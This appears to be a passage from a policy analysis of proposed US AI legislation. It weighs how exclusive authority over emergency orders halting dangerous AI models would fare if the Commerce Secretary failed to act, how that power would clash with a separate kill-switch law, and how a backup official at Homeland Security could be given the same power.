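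Exclusive authority could leave everybody unprotected if the one official who holds it is reluctant to act. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and its AI center already has the task of protecting companies from foreign regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the reactors it licensed, chose to consider fewer harms. A private reviewer that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act or even reply by a certain date.

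A developer can challenge an order, but people harmed by that inaction, such as a laboratory's neighbors, could not use section 8 to compel one. If reviewers drift toward errors that nobody can punish, the Secretary will tend to do too little and the private reviewers will tend to ask for too much. A state could perhaps still sue under a general law on dangerous products, since the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials and the bill preserves such laws. That would be slow and uncertain in an emergency.

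When a single authority fails, the result also depends on what it controls. When the only body that could approve federally funded IVF research ceased to exist, that research stopped. But if the only official who can halt a dangerous model does nothing, the model stays on sale. Exclusive authority is therefore riskier for emergency powers than for licensing powers, at least for anyone worried mainly about catastrophes.

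Passing the AI Kill Switch Act as well would add a second authority, but the two bills would work poorly together. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other law from authorizing such a halt unless that law expressly referred to section 8. If Homeland Security ordered a company to shut down a model, the company would cite that provision and might keep the model running during the legal dispute. The department could reply that it was responding to an incident, not to an imminent catastrophic risk, or that the Kill Switch Act had passed later and prevailed.

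Congress could instead let a second official use section 8. If the Secretary had not answered a private reviewer's warning within, say, 48 hours, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue the provisional order, under the same definition of catastrophic risk and with the same expiry dates and court review. False alarms would become somewhat more common, because two officials could mistakenly stop a safe model. But the grounds for stopping a model would stay the same, and the developer could challenge either official's order in the same court.
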